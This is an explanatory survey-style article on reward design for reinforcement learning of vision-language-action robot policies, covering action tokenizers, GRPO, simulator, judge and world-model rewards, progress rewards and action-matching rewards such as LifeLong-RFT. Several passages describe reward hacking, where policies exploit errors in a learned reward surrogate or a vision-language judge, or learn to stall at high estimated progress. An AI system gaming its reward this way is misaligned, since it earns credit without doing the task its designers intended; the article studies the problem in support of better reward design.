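# Reward design for robot reinforcement learning without environment feedback or learned reward models

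## How robot policies are trained and where their rewards usually come from

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called a *policy*, by trial and error. The policy chooses an action, the action receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and an update makes high-scoring actions more likely. In robotics, the reward normally comes from outside the policy. A simulator checks whether the object ended up where it should, or a second neural network rates progress from camera images. Some recent methods use neither and compute the reward from the action itself, for instance from its distance to the action a human operator took in the same situation. This requires far fewer resources, but an action can closely resemble the operator's and still fail to pick up the object. The value of such rewards depends on how well ordinary training already works and on the resources the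 usual rewards require.

### From an instruction to a motor command

Suppose a robot arm at a table has a camera above it and is told to "pick up the banana". Its policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which starts from a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) and learns to output movement. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) counts a system as a VLA model only if it takes both camera images and a natural-language instruction as input and produces the motion itself, rather than choosing a ready-made skill from a list.

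*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy's input as the camera image, the robot's joint readings and the instruction. An action is typically seven numbers, six for the position and orientation of the hand and one for the gripper. The policy predicts several actions at once, called an *action chunk*. The arm carries out the chunk, the camera takes a new image, and the policy predicts the next chunk. To pick up the banana, one chunk might lower the hand, the next close the gripper, and a third lift the banana.

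A vision-language model outputs discrete symbols (tokens), so a VLA model built directly on one must encode motion as tokens. The simplest method, used by the early VLA models RT-2 and OpenVLA, is to divide the range of each dimension into bins and give each bin a token. A chunk of five steps in seven dimensions, the example in *TokenPB* (2026), then takes 35 tokens. Neighbouring tokens in such a sequence are nearly the same, so a network can reach a low training error just by copying the latest one.

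The tokenizer in *FAST* (2025) avoids this by describing each dimension of the chunk as a sum of waves. It first rescales the data, so that the 1st and 99th percentiles land on −1 and 1. Then it applies the discrete cosine transform to each dimension separately. For a chunk of $H$ steps with values $x_0,\dots,x_{H-1}$, the coefficients are

$$X_k = c_k\sum_{n=0}^{H-1} x_n \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2H}\right), \qquad c_0=\sqrt{1/H},\quad c_{k>0}=\sqrt{2/H}.$$

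If the hand slows down as it nears the banana, its vertical commands might be −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and 0, which the transform turns into −0.89, −0.63, 0, −0.06 and 0. Dividing these by 0.2, a step size chosen for this example, and rounding to the nearest integer gives −4, −3, 0, 0 and 0. When motion is smooth, the first few coefficients hold almost all of the information. FAST strings the integers of all dimensions together, low frequencies first, and compresses the string with byte-pair encoding, a text-processing method that gives frequent runs of symbols their own tokens. Reversing these steps turns predicted tokens back into motion, but rounding loses some precision, so the five integers decode to −0.72, −0.58, −0.36, −0.13 and 0.00.

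FAST+ is an off-the-shelf version of FAST whose byte-pair vocabulary was trained in advance on a large, mixed collection of robot recordings, so users don't need to fit their own. Many of the later tokenizers that *ActionPiece* (2026) reviews learn the whole code from data, whereas FAST fixes the waves and learns only the compression.

Some policies generate actions without tokens. Diffusion and flow-matching models, which *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) contrasts with token-based models, turn random noise into a chunk of continuous numbers. A flow-matching head learns the direction from any noisy version of a chunk to the true one, then moves that way in small steps. The choice between the two matters for reinforcement learning because the usual algorithms need the probability of the policy's action. A token model already computes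 this probability, but it is hard to get from a flow-matching head. Li and colleagues chose tokens for this reason. Tokens may reduce performance, however. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) introduces LifeLong-RFT, a method that rewards an action for its closeness to a recorded one, and acknowledges that discrete models still perform worse than continuous ones.

### Learning from demonstrations

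Most VLA models learn by imitation. A human operates the arm, and the recording (a *demonstration*) pairs each observation with the action that the human took, the *reference action*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the reference actions. For a token model with observation $o$, instruction $\ell$ and reference tokens $u^*_1, u^*_2, \dots$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \log \pi_\theta\big(u^*_j \mid o, \ell, u^*_{<j}\big)\Big],$$

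where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the arm ever picks up the banana.

Most results in this field come from two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and SimplerEnv. LIBERO has 130 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and its suites test whether a policy can handle changed positions (Spatial), objects (Object) and goals (Goal), and longer sequences of steps (Long). Researchers usually report the share of attempts that succeed. SimplerEnv simulates the scenes of two real robots, a Google robot and a WidowX arm, so that researchers can test policies trained on real recordings without the hardware. It also varies conditions such as lighting, background and camera angle to test whether the policy still succeeds.

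*Towards Long-Lived Robots* gives the two usual complaints about SFT, that it needs many demonstrations and that it makes a policy forget what it could do before. The SimpleVLA-RL experiments measured both. On the first, Li and colleagues' policy averaged a 91.0% success rate with 500 demonstrations for each LIBERO suite, but 48.9% with one demonstration per task, and only 17.3% on LIBERO-Long.

To measure forgetting, the one-demonstration policy was trained further on nine tasks of a suite, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning, and tracked on the tenth. SFT drove success on the held-out LIBERO-Goal tasks to 0% almost immediately, though it raised success on one held-out LIBERO-Object task from 57.8% to 74.6%. Reinforcement learning improved the held-out task in every case. The comparison somewhat favors reinforcement learning, because it used a simulator's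 assessment of each attempt, while SFT had only recordings.

### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

In reinforcement learning the policy produces its own actions and learns from their scores. A raw score has little meaning without a baseline: 0.7 is good if the policy usually gets 0.4, and bad if it usually gets 0.9. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning in language models, drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same input and compares them with one another. The *advantage* of answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, is

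$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $s_R$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose that four attempts at the banana earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6, so the deviations from it are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04)/4, or about 0.21. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. Training then makes the actions in the first two attempts more probable and those in the last two less probable, and it reinforces the first attempt three times as strongly as the second.

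GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage relative to the mean and spread of rewards in its group, so rewards of 0.09, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.04 give the same advantages as rewards ten times as large. The best of four hopeless attempts can therefore be reinforced as strongly as the best of four good ones. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

The update then maximises

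$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_i|}\min\!\Big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $|\tau_i|$ is the length of attempt $i$, and $r_{i,t}$ is the probability of its $t$-th action under the new policy divided by the action's probability under the policy that produced the attempt. Clipping limits how far each update moves the policy. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, actions in the first attempt above stop contributing once they are 1.2 times as probable as they were originally, and actions in the third stop once they are 0.8 times as probable. If an update moves an action's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so clipping doesn't weaken the correction.

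The last term is the *KL penalty*, weighted by $\beta$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's own actions, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier policy. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. The penalty preserves old behaviour but also discourages new behaviour, so Li and colleagues removed it to let the policy explore. On LIBERO-Long, success rose slightly, and training stayed stable and took about 10% less time. The penalty may be unnecessary when the reward is as reliable as a simulator's success check, but a less reliable reward could well need it.

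GRPO can use any number as the reward $R_i$, so the quality of the training depends on where that number comes from. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead learns from pairs of better and worse answers, without a numerical reward.

### Four usual sources of reward

The most direct source of reward is a simulator that can check whether the task succeeded. SimpleVLA-RL gives every token of an attempt a reward of 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This *outcome reward* needs no design beyond the success check, and it can replace most of the demonstrations. Starting from the one-demonstration policy, Li and colleagues raised the LIBERO average from 48.9% to 96.9%, more than SFT reached with the full set. The reward also doesn't depend on how the robot completes the task, so the policy can learn methods that weren't demonstrated. In one task from RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated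 benchmark, every demonstration showed the arm grasping a can and carrying it to a pot, but the trained policy learned to push the can there.

Training this way requires a simulated copy of the task and a great many *rollouts*, attempts in which the policy's actions affect what happens next. A policy that never succeeds gets no signal to learn from. On five RoboTwin tasks, a policy without task demonstrations started at a 0% success rate and stayed there through reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations per task, it started at 7.3%, and reinforcement learning raised that to 25.4%. A simulator also only approximates the real task. On four tasks with real arms, training in simulation raised the success rate from 17.5% to 38.5%, so most attempts still failed.

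A *dense* reward gives points for partial progress, so the policy receives a learning signal before its first success. Engineers have traditionally written such rewards by hand for each task. In *TGRPO*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write them from the task description and the simulator's code. For putting groceries into a basket, the reward is −2 while the hand is far from the object, 2 as it approaches, 4 when it is ready to grasp, 8 once it has lifted the object and 16 when the object is in the basket. Dropping the object earns −4. The program reads object positions directly from the simulator, but these positions are not directly available on a real table.

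Partial credit can also mislead a policy. TGRPO takes a weighted sum of two advantages, one that compares single steps across attempts and one that compares whole attempts. When Chen and colleagues kept only the step comparison, average success fell to 73.6%, below the 86.4% of plain SFT. On the task with the barbecue sauce, it fell from 74% to 18%. They had to set the two weights by hand for each task and could find no pattern in them.

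A trained judge can rate progress without access to object positions. In *VLA-RL* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the judge is a vision-language model fine-tuned on labels that a program generates from successful attempts. The program splits each attempt wherever the gripper opens or closes markedly, then labels as good the actions leading up to any moment within each segment when the hand almost stops. In the banana task, it would label the actions leading up to the pause just before the grasp. These labels are guesses about what progress looks like, and Lu and colleagues accept that they may miss the finer points of dexterous work. Since the labels come only from successes, the judge may also have little basis for recognizing a near miss.

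VLA-RL adds the judge's score to the simulator's success reward. Because it uses PPO, it also needs a baseline network alongside the policy and the judge. Removing the judge lowered success on LIBERO-Spatial from 90.2% to 85.8%. Making the policy's sampling less random lowered it by the same amount, which suggests some caution about crediting the judge in particular.

The fourth source replaces the simulator with a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera will see after given actions. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, trained a small one (138 million parameters) on LIBERO recordings. The policy proposes a chunk, the world model generates the frames $\hat{o}$ that would follow, and the reward is their similarity to the frames $o$ of a demonstration:

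$$R=-\sum_{t}\big[\lambda_1\,L_1(\hat{o}_t,o_t)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(\hat{o}_t,o_t)\big].$$

$L_1$ is the pixel-by-pixel difference, and LPIPS is a learned measure of visual difference. The best variant also passes the demonstrated actions through the world model and compares the two sets of generated frames, so rendering flaws affect both sets alike. Because the policy has a flow-matching head, another network adds noise at each of the head's ten steps to give the probabilities GRPO requires. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

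Reinforcement learning took 400 steps on four A800 GPUs, not counting the world model's training. The SFT before it took 150,000 steps. Li and colleagues also tried a reward without a world model, using only the distance between proposed and demonstrated actions. It raised the success rate by 1.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the world-model reward. This is one small comparison on one benchmark, but it is direct evidence about rewards computed from actions alone. Both rewards tie the policy to the demonstrations, which the researchers say limits its chance of surpassing them.

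| System | Source of reward | Policy before reinforcement learning | LIBERO suite | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVLA-RL | Simulator's success check | OpenVLA-OFT | Average of four | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| TGRPO | Staged reward written by a language model | OpenVLA | Object | 86.4% | 91.0% |
| VLA-RL | Success check plus trained judge | OpenVLA | Average of four | 76.5% | 81.0% |
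| VLA-RFT | Image similarity in a world model | Small VLA-Adapter variant | Average of four | 86.6% | 91.1% |

The rows can't be used to rank the rewards, because the starting policies and algorithms differ. The TGRPO figure is probably also too high, because Chen and colleagues trained several times on each task and reported the best result. All four systems started from a policy that SFT had already made fairly competent.

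### How a policy exploits a learned reward

A network trained to predict rewards is reliable only near its training data. Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies*, use such a network to train a policy that steers a simulated unicycle towards a target. Running every candidate action chunk would take a lot of computation, so they use rewards from earlier rollouts to train a *reward surrogate*, which predicts the reward from the observation and the chunk. GRPO then samples chunks, perturbs them to explore, and scores them with the surrogate alone.

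GRPO reinforces chunks that score high, even when the high score comes from an error in the surrogate. Suppose two unfamiliar chunks both have a true score of −1.0, but the surrogate predicts −1.3 for one and −0.7 for the other. Their advantages are then −1 and +1, so the policy moves towards the second chunk purely because of the error. Further updates can move the policy to where the surrogate has even less data. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward without achieving what the designer wants.

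Pfrommer and colleagues say overvaluation is to be expected, but they did not measure how often it occurred. Their GRPO policy still had 50% to 85% lower cost than imitation on most of their tests. A unicycle with two controls is also very different from an arm with a camera. But as a safeguard, their training loop regularly measures the policy's true reward in the simulator. When that reward stops improving, the loop runs the policy's current actions in the simulator and refits the surrogate to the results. This safeguard works only with continued access to the environment.

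## What counts as environment feedback, a learned reward model and a process reward

Access to the environment lets a policy act and observe what happens, and it lets a simulator or a person report whether the policy succeeded. Some methods described as working without environment feedback use neither. Others still run the policy and omit only the success report, which saves much less. Listing what each training signal needs makes these methods easier to compare.

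### Four resources

A training signal can draw on rollouts, an outside report of success, a trained judge and demonstrations. In the banana task, a rollout shows what happens when the policy reaches for the banana. A simulator or a person reports success by confirming that the banana has left the table. A trained judge is a network, separate from the policy, whose assessment of the scene or the action determines the score. A demonstration shows how the operator picked the banana up.

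Researchers often treat rollouts and success reports as one thing, probably because a simulator supplies both. With a physical robot, a camera records every attempt automatically, but if the task is to fold a towel, someone still has to decide whether the towel is properly folded.

*Towards Long-Lived Robots* divides existing rewards into ground truth from the environment and estimates from a model. It objects to the simulator's privileged information, the risk of reward hacking, and the amount of interaction both kinds need, whether with a simulator, a world model or a real robot. The last objection is about rollouts and applies wherever the reward comes from. The paper also counts practice in a world model as interaction, which seems right. In VLA-RFT, by Li and colleagues, no arm moves during reinforcement learning, but the policy still learns from the predicted consequences of its actions.

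### Strict and loose senses of "without environment feedback"

In the strict sense, training without environment feedback uses no rollouts. For an observation $o$, an instruction $\ell$ and a proposed chunk $a$, the reward has the form

$$R = f(o,\ell,a),$$

and the observation that would follow $a$ never enters it. In the loose sense, the policy does act, and the reward can depend on everything the robot sees and does,

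$$R = f(\ell,\,o_0,a_0,o_1,a_1,\dots,o_T),$$

but no simulator or person reports whether the attempt succeeded.

LifeLong-RFT meets the strict definition because it scores each proposed chunk separately against a demonstration. T2VLA (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Trust Your Instincts*) meets only the loose one, because it runs the policy and rewards attempts for resembling the policy's own most confident ones. Even under the loose definition, information about success can reach the reward. T2VLA averages confidence over the steps before the environment ends an attempt, and if a simulator ends attempts as soon as they succeed, an attempt's length depends partly on whether it succeeded.

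The difference between the two senses matters most on real hardware, where every rollout takes time and can break something. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, trained policies by trial and error in simulation but used only recordings for their real arm, because they considered exploration unsafe and resetting the scene by hand took too long. A method that needs rollouts would have run into both problems, even if it didn't need success reports.

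"Reward-free" is even vaguer. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a method that learns from preferences between behaviours instead of numerical scores. That method still needs a source of behaviours and a way to decide which is better, so readers can't tell from the term alone which resources it requires.

Without rollouts, success reports or trained judges, a method's reward must be a fixed formula that scores some proposed chunks higher than others. The formula can compare the chunk with recorded demonstrations. It can use the probability that the policy, the only remaining network, assigns to the chunk. Or it can apply a fixed rule to the chunk itself, such as a penalty for jerky motion. A rule that predicted where the hand would end up relative to the banana would need the banana's position and a model of the motion, which amounts to a small simulator.

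Of these three, only demonstrations can contain information about the task that the policy hasn't already learned. A policy can assign high confidence to a bad grasp, and a movement towards the wrong side of the table can be smooth. A reward in the strict sense can therefore provide little information about a new task unless the demonstrations already cover it.

### Outcome, process and progress rewards

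An outcome reward scores the result of a whole attempt, for example 1 if the banana leaves the table and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores an intermediate step. A progress reward is a process reward that measures how much nearer that step brought the task to completion. If $\Phi(s)$ estimates how complete the task is in state $s$, from 0 to 1, the simplest progress reward is

$$r_t = \Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

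An action-matching reward is also a process reward, but it measures resemblance to the operator's action, not progress. Suppose the operator reached the banana from the left. A policy that reaches it from the right and lifts it earns the full outcome reward and good progress rewards, but a low action-matching reward. Conversely, if a policy copies the operator's path two centimetres too high and closes the gripper above the banana, it can earn a high action-matching reward but no outcome reward.

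An outcome reward spread over many steps is still an outcome reward, not a process reward. In a successful SimpleVLA-RL attempt, a clumsy detour on the way to a banana gets the same reward as grasping it.

The distinction between process and outcome rewards became prominent in language-model reasoning, where a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels for each step of mathematical solutions. This model picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained only on final answers.

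### Trained judges of progress

For robots, someone or something has to supply $\Phi$. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a vision-language model to estimate it from several cameras at once. Their data came from about 3,400 hours of robot and human video. People marked the keyframes between sub-tasks, and each sub-task received an equal share of the progress from 0 to 1. The model sees the start, the goal, and a "before" and an "after" state $s_p$ and $s_q$. It then predicts the change as a fraction of the change that was possible:

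$$\mathcal{H}(s_p,s_q)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\Phi(s_q)-\Phi(s_p)}{1-\Phi(s_p)} & \text{if the task moved forward,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi(s_q)-\Phi(s_p)}{\Phi(s_p)} & \text{if it moved back.}\end{cases}$$

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half of the remaining distance, so the label is 0.5. Falling from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half of the progress made, so the label is −0.5. With these fractions, a long chain of predictions can't push the estimated progress above 1 or below 0. Errors can still build up along the chain, so Tan and colleagues average this running estimate with one measured from the start and one measured from the goal. Using only one of these estimates lowered the success rate on three real tasks from 85.0% to between 62.5% and 70.0%.

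The judge also decides when the task is finished. Once estimated progress reaches 0.95, the policy receives a success reward of 1. This removes the need for an outside report, but the judge can be wrong. When Tan and colleagues had it classify the results of 180 real attempts, it got 13 wrong, compared with 29 for GPT-5.

Even an accurate judge can teach the wrong behaviour if its estimates enter the reward carelessly. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Adding up the simple progress reward in this way gives

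$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

The policy can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, so it maximises the second sum, which grows with every step spent at high progress. Suppose the task is to put a banana in a bowl, and the hand is holding it above the rim at a progress of 0.9. Letting go succeeds half the time and otherwise drops the banana on the floor, where progress is 0. Waiting earns nothing, but letting go earns either 0.1 or −0.9, an average of −0.4 before discounting, so the policy learns to wait.

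Tan and colleagues correct this with a reward of

$$r_t = r_{\text{success}}+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

The extra $\gamma$ makes the discounted progress terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ over an unlimited run, whatever the policy does. In the example, they total −0.9 whether the policy waits or lets go. The two choices differ only in the success reward, which waiting never earns. When the researchers removed the correction, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, because the policies reached states that were good enough and stopped there.

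With the correction, the judge helped on real robots, where success across eight tasks was 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for reinforcement learning with a success reward alone. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. In simulation, the final success rates were close, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but the judge reduced the rollouts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate from 560 to 395.

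*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used a trained judge as the only source of reward for policies that began with random movements. At each step, the judge reads the goal and recent video frames, describes what has changed, and gives a progress score between −100 and 100. The policies received no success reports or demonstrations. They reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 was the judge and 5 when Gemini was.

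Comparing the judge's progress estimates with the true results showed how these methods failed. With GPT-5 or Gemini, policies mostly learned behaviour that scored well without solving the task. With SOLE-R1, the judge usually rated the task as unsolved, but its rewards were sometimes too flat or noisy for the policy to improve. Much of SOLE-R1's resistance to reward hacking seems to come from training on examples of failure. Schroeder and colleagues created these by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations and playing parts of real videos backwards. When they trained the judge on expert attempts with only simple reversals, reward hacking increased substantially. This adds to the concern about VLA-RL, whose judge was trained only on successes.

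SOLE-R1 rewards the level of progress directly, which should encourage the robot to wait, according to Tan and colleagues' analysis. Schroeder and colleagues tried a corrected version of the reward and found the simple one sufficient. The risk may depend on the task, since the reward encourages waiting mainly when the last step can undo earlier progress.

SOLE-R1 is also demonstration-free only in the sense that its policy sees no demonstrations. Its judge learned to estimate progress from 41,000 videos derived from expert recordings, and the labels for the simulated videos came from exact object positions. New tasks can reuse this information through the judge, but someone had to collect it first.

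### Why training without rollouts requires process rewards

A method without rollouts takes an observation from a recording, has the policy propose a chunk of actions, scores the chunk and moves on to another observation. The robot never executes the chunk, so there is no finished attempt whose outcome could be checked. Every reward therefore has to apply to a single step, which makes it a process reward.

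Measured progress isn't available for the proposed chunk either, because it depends on the next observation, and the one in the recording followed the operator's action. When Fei and colleagues trained their real arm, they measured progress within the recordings and had the policy imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on actions that advanced the task further. They report average gains of 66.8% and 86.7% over SFT for two policies. This weighting can't score an action that isn't in the recordings.

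A trained network, such as the reward surrogate of Pfrommer and colleagues, could estimate the value of an unexecuted chunk. But that surrogate is a learned reward model trained on earlier rollouts.

### Borderline cases

SRPO, the method of Fei and colleagues, gives failed attempts partial credit for resembling successful ones. In each round of training, the simulator reports which attempts succeeded. A pretrained video network called V-JEPA 2 then turns the video of every attempt into a list of numbers. SRPO groups the successes into clusters, one for each way of doing the task, and measures the distance $d_i$ from each failure to the nearest cluster centre. With $\bar d$ and $s_d$ as the mean and standard deviation of these distances, and $\sigma$ as the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the reward is

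$$g_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for a success,}\\[1ex] 0.8\,\sigma\!\left(-\dfrac{d_i-\bar d}{s_d}\right) & \text{for a failure.}\end{cases}$$

A failure at the average distance earns 0.4, and one a standard deviation closer earns about 0.58. The scale is relative, so an average failure earns 0.4 whether the policy comes close to succeeding or misses badly. If the batch contains no successes, there is nothing to compare the failures with.

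Fei and colleagues say the method needs no external demonstrations or manual reward design, but it still needs the success report to pick its reference attempts. The video network is also used to judge attempts, though nobody trained it to give rewards. When the researchers replaced it with ImageBind, a general-purpose network for images and other data, training levelled off at about 85% success. The reward reflects progress, but each attempt receives a single score at the end, so it is closer to an outcome reward with partial credit than to a process reward.

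Starting from one demonstration per task, SRPO raised average success on LIBERO from 48.9% to 99.2%. Most of that gain probably comes from the success report, since SimpleVLA-RL reached 96.9% from the same starting point with the report alone. Partial credit seems to have added about 2 points on average. Partial credit matters more for long tasks, where complete successes are rarer at first. On LIBERO-Long, SRPO reached 98.6%, compared with 91.7% for SimpleVLA-RL.

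When Fei and colleagues replaced the policy's own successes with 50 fixed expert recordings per task, training on LIBERO-Object took nearly 1.4 times as many steps and still levelled off at a lower success rate. They attribute the difference to the policy finding solutions that the recordings don't contain. A reward that compares actions with demonstrations may well have the same weakness.

Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Then-Act*, learn a reward from the order of video frames. They shuffle the frames of expert videos, keep the first frame in place, and train a vision-language model to put the rest back in order. Shuffling stops the model from simply giving later frames higher scores. The model then stays fixed while a policy acts. Every 15 steps, it ranks a shuffled set of the latest frames, and the reward is the Spearman correlation between its ranks $p_i$ and the true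 order $q_i$. For $n$ frames without ties, this is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If the model puts four frames in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the reward is 0.8. A complete reversal gives −1.

Maksyuta and colleagues call this reward-free control, and the policy receives no reward from the environment. By the definitions above, though, the method is free of environment feedback only in the loose sense, and it relies on a trained judge. Its reward also isn't quite a progress reward, because the correlation measures order and ignores distance. A hand that moves steadily towards the banana can earn close to 1 whether it covers two centimetres or twenty.

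Rank-Then-Act's reward can mislead the policy. In a test video that repeatedly moved forward and back, the method kept adding reward for short windows although the task got no closer to completion. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the model sometimes gave high scores to failed attempts that looked plausible. On three levels of the puzzle game Catrap, Rank-Then-Act had success rates of 100%, 72% and 32%, compared with 50%, 7% and 20% for a reward for completing the level, perhaps because the completion reward came too rarely to guide learning. On the longer game Kirby, the completion reward did better, with 40% against 7% for Rank-Then-Act.

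Shu, Lin and Wang (2025), in *RFTF*, also learn from temporal order, but they turn it into a value for each state. Their value model $V$ learns to score later frames of a demonstration above earlier ones by minimising the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(V(s_{t+\Delta t},\ell)-V(s_t,\ell)\big).$$

This requires video but no recorded actions. It also assumes that every moment of a demonstration improves on the one before, so if the operator fumbles the banana and picks it up again, the fumble counts as progress. The reward for each step is $R_t=\gamma V(s_{t+1},\ell)-V(s_t,\ell)$, the same corrected form as in Robo-Dopamine.

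RFTF might therefore look like a method that replaces the success report with a judge, but its advantage includes both:

$$A_t=\eta\Big[I+\sum_{n=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{n-t}R_n\Big].$$

Here $I$ is +1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed, $\lambda$ controls how quickly the influence of later rewards fades, and $\eta$ is 0.25 for successes and 1 for failures. RFTF applies the outcome of the whole attempt to every step, so it depends on all four resources.

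Shu and colleagues tested RFTF on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that gives the robot five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes before failing. The average rose only slightly, from 4.047 to 4.081 for one policy and from 4.283 to 4.296 for another. These averages use the three best checkpoints of each run, and that selection alone might explain gains this small.

### The methods and what they need

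Most of the policies below began with SFT on demonstrations, so the last column covers only demonstrations that the reward uses directly or that were used to train the judge.

| Method | Rollouts | Outside report of success | Trained judge | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeLong-RFT | No | No | No | Yes, as reference actions |
| T2VLA | Yes | No | No, uses the policy's confidence | No |
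| SimpleVLA-RL | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| TGRPO | Yes | Yes, from object positions | No, uses a written program | No |
| VLA-RL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Successful attempts train the judge |
| VLA-RFT | In a world model | No | Learned image comparison | Yes, as reference frames |
| SRPO | Yes | Yes | Pretrained video network | No |
| RFTF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Videos train the judge |
| Rank-Then-Act | Yes | No | Yes | Videos train the judge |
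| Robo-Dopamine | Yes | No, the judge decides | Yes | Train the judge, plus one per new task |
| SOLE-R1 | Yes | No | Yes | Videos train the judge |

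## Rewarding an action for its closeness to a recorded one

LifeLong-RFT is the only method in the table above that uses no rollouts, success reports or learned reward model. It rewards each proposed action chunk for how closely it matches the operator's recorded chunk in the same situation. The comparison takes a few lines of arithmetic, but small choices in it determine which chunks the policy learns to prefer.

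### One training step

In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, Yuan Liu and colleagues start with NORA-Long, a pretrained VLA model that outputs FAST+ tokens. Suppose an operator has recorded a demonstration of picking up a banana. During training, the policy receives the instruction and one frame of the recording, perhaps showing the open gripper just above the banana. It then samples eight action chunks. Several might lower the gripper, one might stop short, and another might drift to the left. A program scores each chunk by how close it is to the operator's, without the robot executing any of them, and GRPO uses the scores to update the policy.

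SFT uses the same recordings but directly raises the probability of the operator's tokens. LifeLong-RFT uses the operator's chunk only to score chunks that the policy proposes, and the update changes the probabilities of those proposed chunks. The eight chunks have to differ because the policy can't learn from equal scores. Liu and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely but still leaves some variety.

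Liu and colleagues update all of the network's parameters, with a learning rate of one millionth, on eight H20 GPUs. They train for 15 passes over the data for three of the LIBERO suites and 35 for LIBERO-Long. They keep the KL penalty, with a weight of only 0.001. Removing it did no harm in SimpleVLA-RL, where a simulator checked success, but they report no run without it, so its importance for this reward is unknown.

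### The three parts of the score

The first part, the *Quantized Action Consistency Reward*, compares tokens. If the policy proposes tokens $u_1,\dots,u_U$ and the reference tokens are $u^*_1,\dots,u^*_V$, it is

$$R_{\text{token}}=\frac{1}{\max(U,V)}\sum_{j=1}^{\min(U,V)}\mathbb{1}\big[u_j=u^*_j\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first proposed token has to equal the first reference token, the second has to equal the second, and so on. The formula allows for different lengths because FAST uses more tokens for complicated motion than for simple motion. In *FAST*, a one-second chunk took 20 tokens on average for one set of robot recordings and 29 for another with the same seven action dimensions.

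The second part, the *Continuous Trajectory Alignment Reward*, compares motion. The program decodes both token sequences into $H$ steps. Each step has a gripper state $g_t$ and a pose $y_t$ of $K$ numbers, which are either the position and orientation of the hand or the joint angles. The pose error $d_t$ is the average absolute difference over those numbers:

$$d_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|y_{t,k}-y^*_{t,k}\big|,\qquad R_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(0.8\,e^{-5d_t}+0.2\,\mathbb{1}\big[g_t=g^*_t\big]\Big).$$

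The third part, the *Format Compliance Reward* or $R_{\text{format}}$, is 1 if the tokens decode into a chunk with the right number of steps and dimensions, and 0 if they don't. A chunk that doesn't decode also gets 0 for the other two parts. The total is

$$R=0.7\,R_{\text{token}}+0.3\,R_{\text{traj}}+0.1\,R_{\text{format}},$$

so a perfect copy of the operator's chunk earns 1.1.

The policy's motion is compared with the decoded reference tokens, not the original recording, so a perfect token match always gives a pose error of exactly zero, despite FAST's rounding. FAST+ decodes every dimension to a continuous number, including the gripper state, so the program presumably rounds that value to "open" or "closed" before testing whether the two states are equal.

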